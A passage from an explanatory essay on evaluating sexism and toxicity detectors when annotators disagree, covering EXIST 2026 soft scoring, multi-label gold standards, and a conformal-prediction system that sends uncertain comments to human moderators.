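Choosing objectification lowers the score less than missing the sexism does, as the organisers intend. Choosing a rare subcategory lowers it more, because a wrong rare label counts as a lot of false information. Whether that is fair depends on the consequences. An unfounded label of sexual violence can do more damage than a missed stereotype, but the larger penalty could also lead a detector to avoid rare labels.

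The measure is also hard to interpret. EXIST's soft version compares the detector's probabilities with the share of annotators who chose each label. *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026* (Fasulo, Gravina and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that won the soft ranking for the five subcategories of sexism in memes. Its score was −2.89, or 0.35 after rescaling, and few readers could tell from either number how good the system is.

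The same team came only eighth when the contest scored final labels instead of probabilities. The two rankings covered different sets of entries, and Fasulo and colleagues assigned every category with a probability of at least 0.5 without tuning that threshold. Their result still shows that a system can be the best at predicting how people will split but mediocre at choosing a label, which a platform needs to do well whenever it acts without a human.

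EXIST is better evidence than LeWiDi that these methods are being used, at least for harmful language. It adopted learning with disagreement in 2023 and draws far more teams. In 2026, 122 teams submitted 1,306 sets of results, of which 523 were soft. Most entrants still submit ordinary labels, and the organisers still report macro F1 next to ICM.

### More than one right answer

EXIST also lets a meme have several correct subcategories. Each annotator can tick more than one, and every subcategory that at least two annotators ticked becomes a gold label. A detector that labels a meme as both stereotyping and objectification gets full credit if at least two annotators ticked each one.

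Ordinary scoring excludes items on which no category reaches the threshold. Plaza and colleagues describe this as a rule for cases without a majority class, but it disproportionately removes subtle items. Under the same rule, the 2023 sexism contest would have lost more than a third of its sexist test posts, including most of the backhanded compliments. The EXIST videos have a related weakness. Only two students labelled each one, so a soft label can only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

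Accepting any label that at least one annotator chose would keep disputed posts in the evaluation, but it would also reward guessing. On a post with three different votes, a program that picks one of 11 subcategories at random would be right 27 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent if only one label were accepted. A label that one annotator chose carelessly would also count as correct.

The method used to build one of the LeWiDi datasets could help filter out careless votes. Four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs and explained each label, and then all four judged whether every label and explanation was valid. A team could do the same with disputed posts and accept only the labels that pass the second round. This takes considerable work, since the 1,933 explanations needed 7,732 judgements, but a team would only have to do it for the disputed part of a test set.

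### Separate scores and human review

Publishing separate scores for undisputed and disputed posts needs no new formula. Suppose a balanced test set has 120 undisputed posts and 80 disputed ones whose labels an expert has settled. One detector gets all the undisputed posts and half of the disputed ones right. Another gets 80 percent of each group right. If their errors fall evenly on both classes, each has a macro F1 of 0.80 on the whole set. Scored separately on undisputed and disputed posts, the first detector gets 1.00 and 0.50, and the second gets 0.80 on both. A platform that sends doubtful posts to human reviewers would want the first detector, while a platform without reviewers might not care which it used.

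Villate-Castillo and colleagues built a system for the platform with reviewers. They trained one model to predict both whether a comment is toxic and how much annotators would disagree about it. Their disagreement score is

d = 1 − 2 × |share who say "toxic" − 0.5|

so a comment that seven of ten people call toxic scores 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6, and an even split scores 1. They then applied conformal prediction, a method that uses a set of comments with known labels to turn a model's answer into a set of possible answers. They set it up so that the set contains the gold label at least 90 percent of the time. If the set contains both "toxic" and "not toxic", a person reviews the comment. A person also reviews it if the predicted range of disagreement exceeds a limit that the moderators choose.

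They report that the combined model expressed its uncertainty better than two separate models and made the review process more efficient. The 90 percent guarantee holds only if new comments resemble the ones used for calibration. New comments may not, because the researchers kept only those with at least ten annotators, about 388,000 out of 2 million, which raised the toxic share from 8 to 39 percent.

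Their way of scoring such a system is worth copying. One measure is the proportion of comments sent to moderators that the model would have got wrong. A system that sent every comment to moderators would catch every error, but they would spend most of their time on comments the model had right. For subcategories, a team could report macro F1 on the posts the detector labels itself, together with the share it sends to moderators.

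Even with these scoring methods, a moderator has to decide whether to remove a post, and under EU law a platform that removes one has to state the ground. Defenders of soft labels can reply that the shares of readers who chose each label make the decision explicit. A platform could escalate any post that a fifth of readers would take as a threat, and remove posts as insults only when most readers agree. Majority labels apply the same threshold of one half to both categories without anyone having chosen it.

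Besides a disagreement score, the reviewer would also need to know which labels people disagreed on. A split between "insult" and "harmless" affects whether to act on a post at all, while a split between "insult" and "threat" affects how urgently to act. Villate-Castillo and colleagues' model distinguishes only toxic from non-toxic posts, so it can detect the first kind of dispute but not the second.
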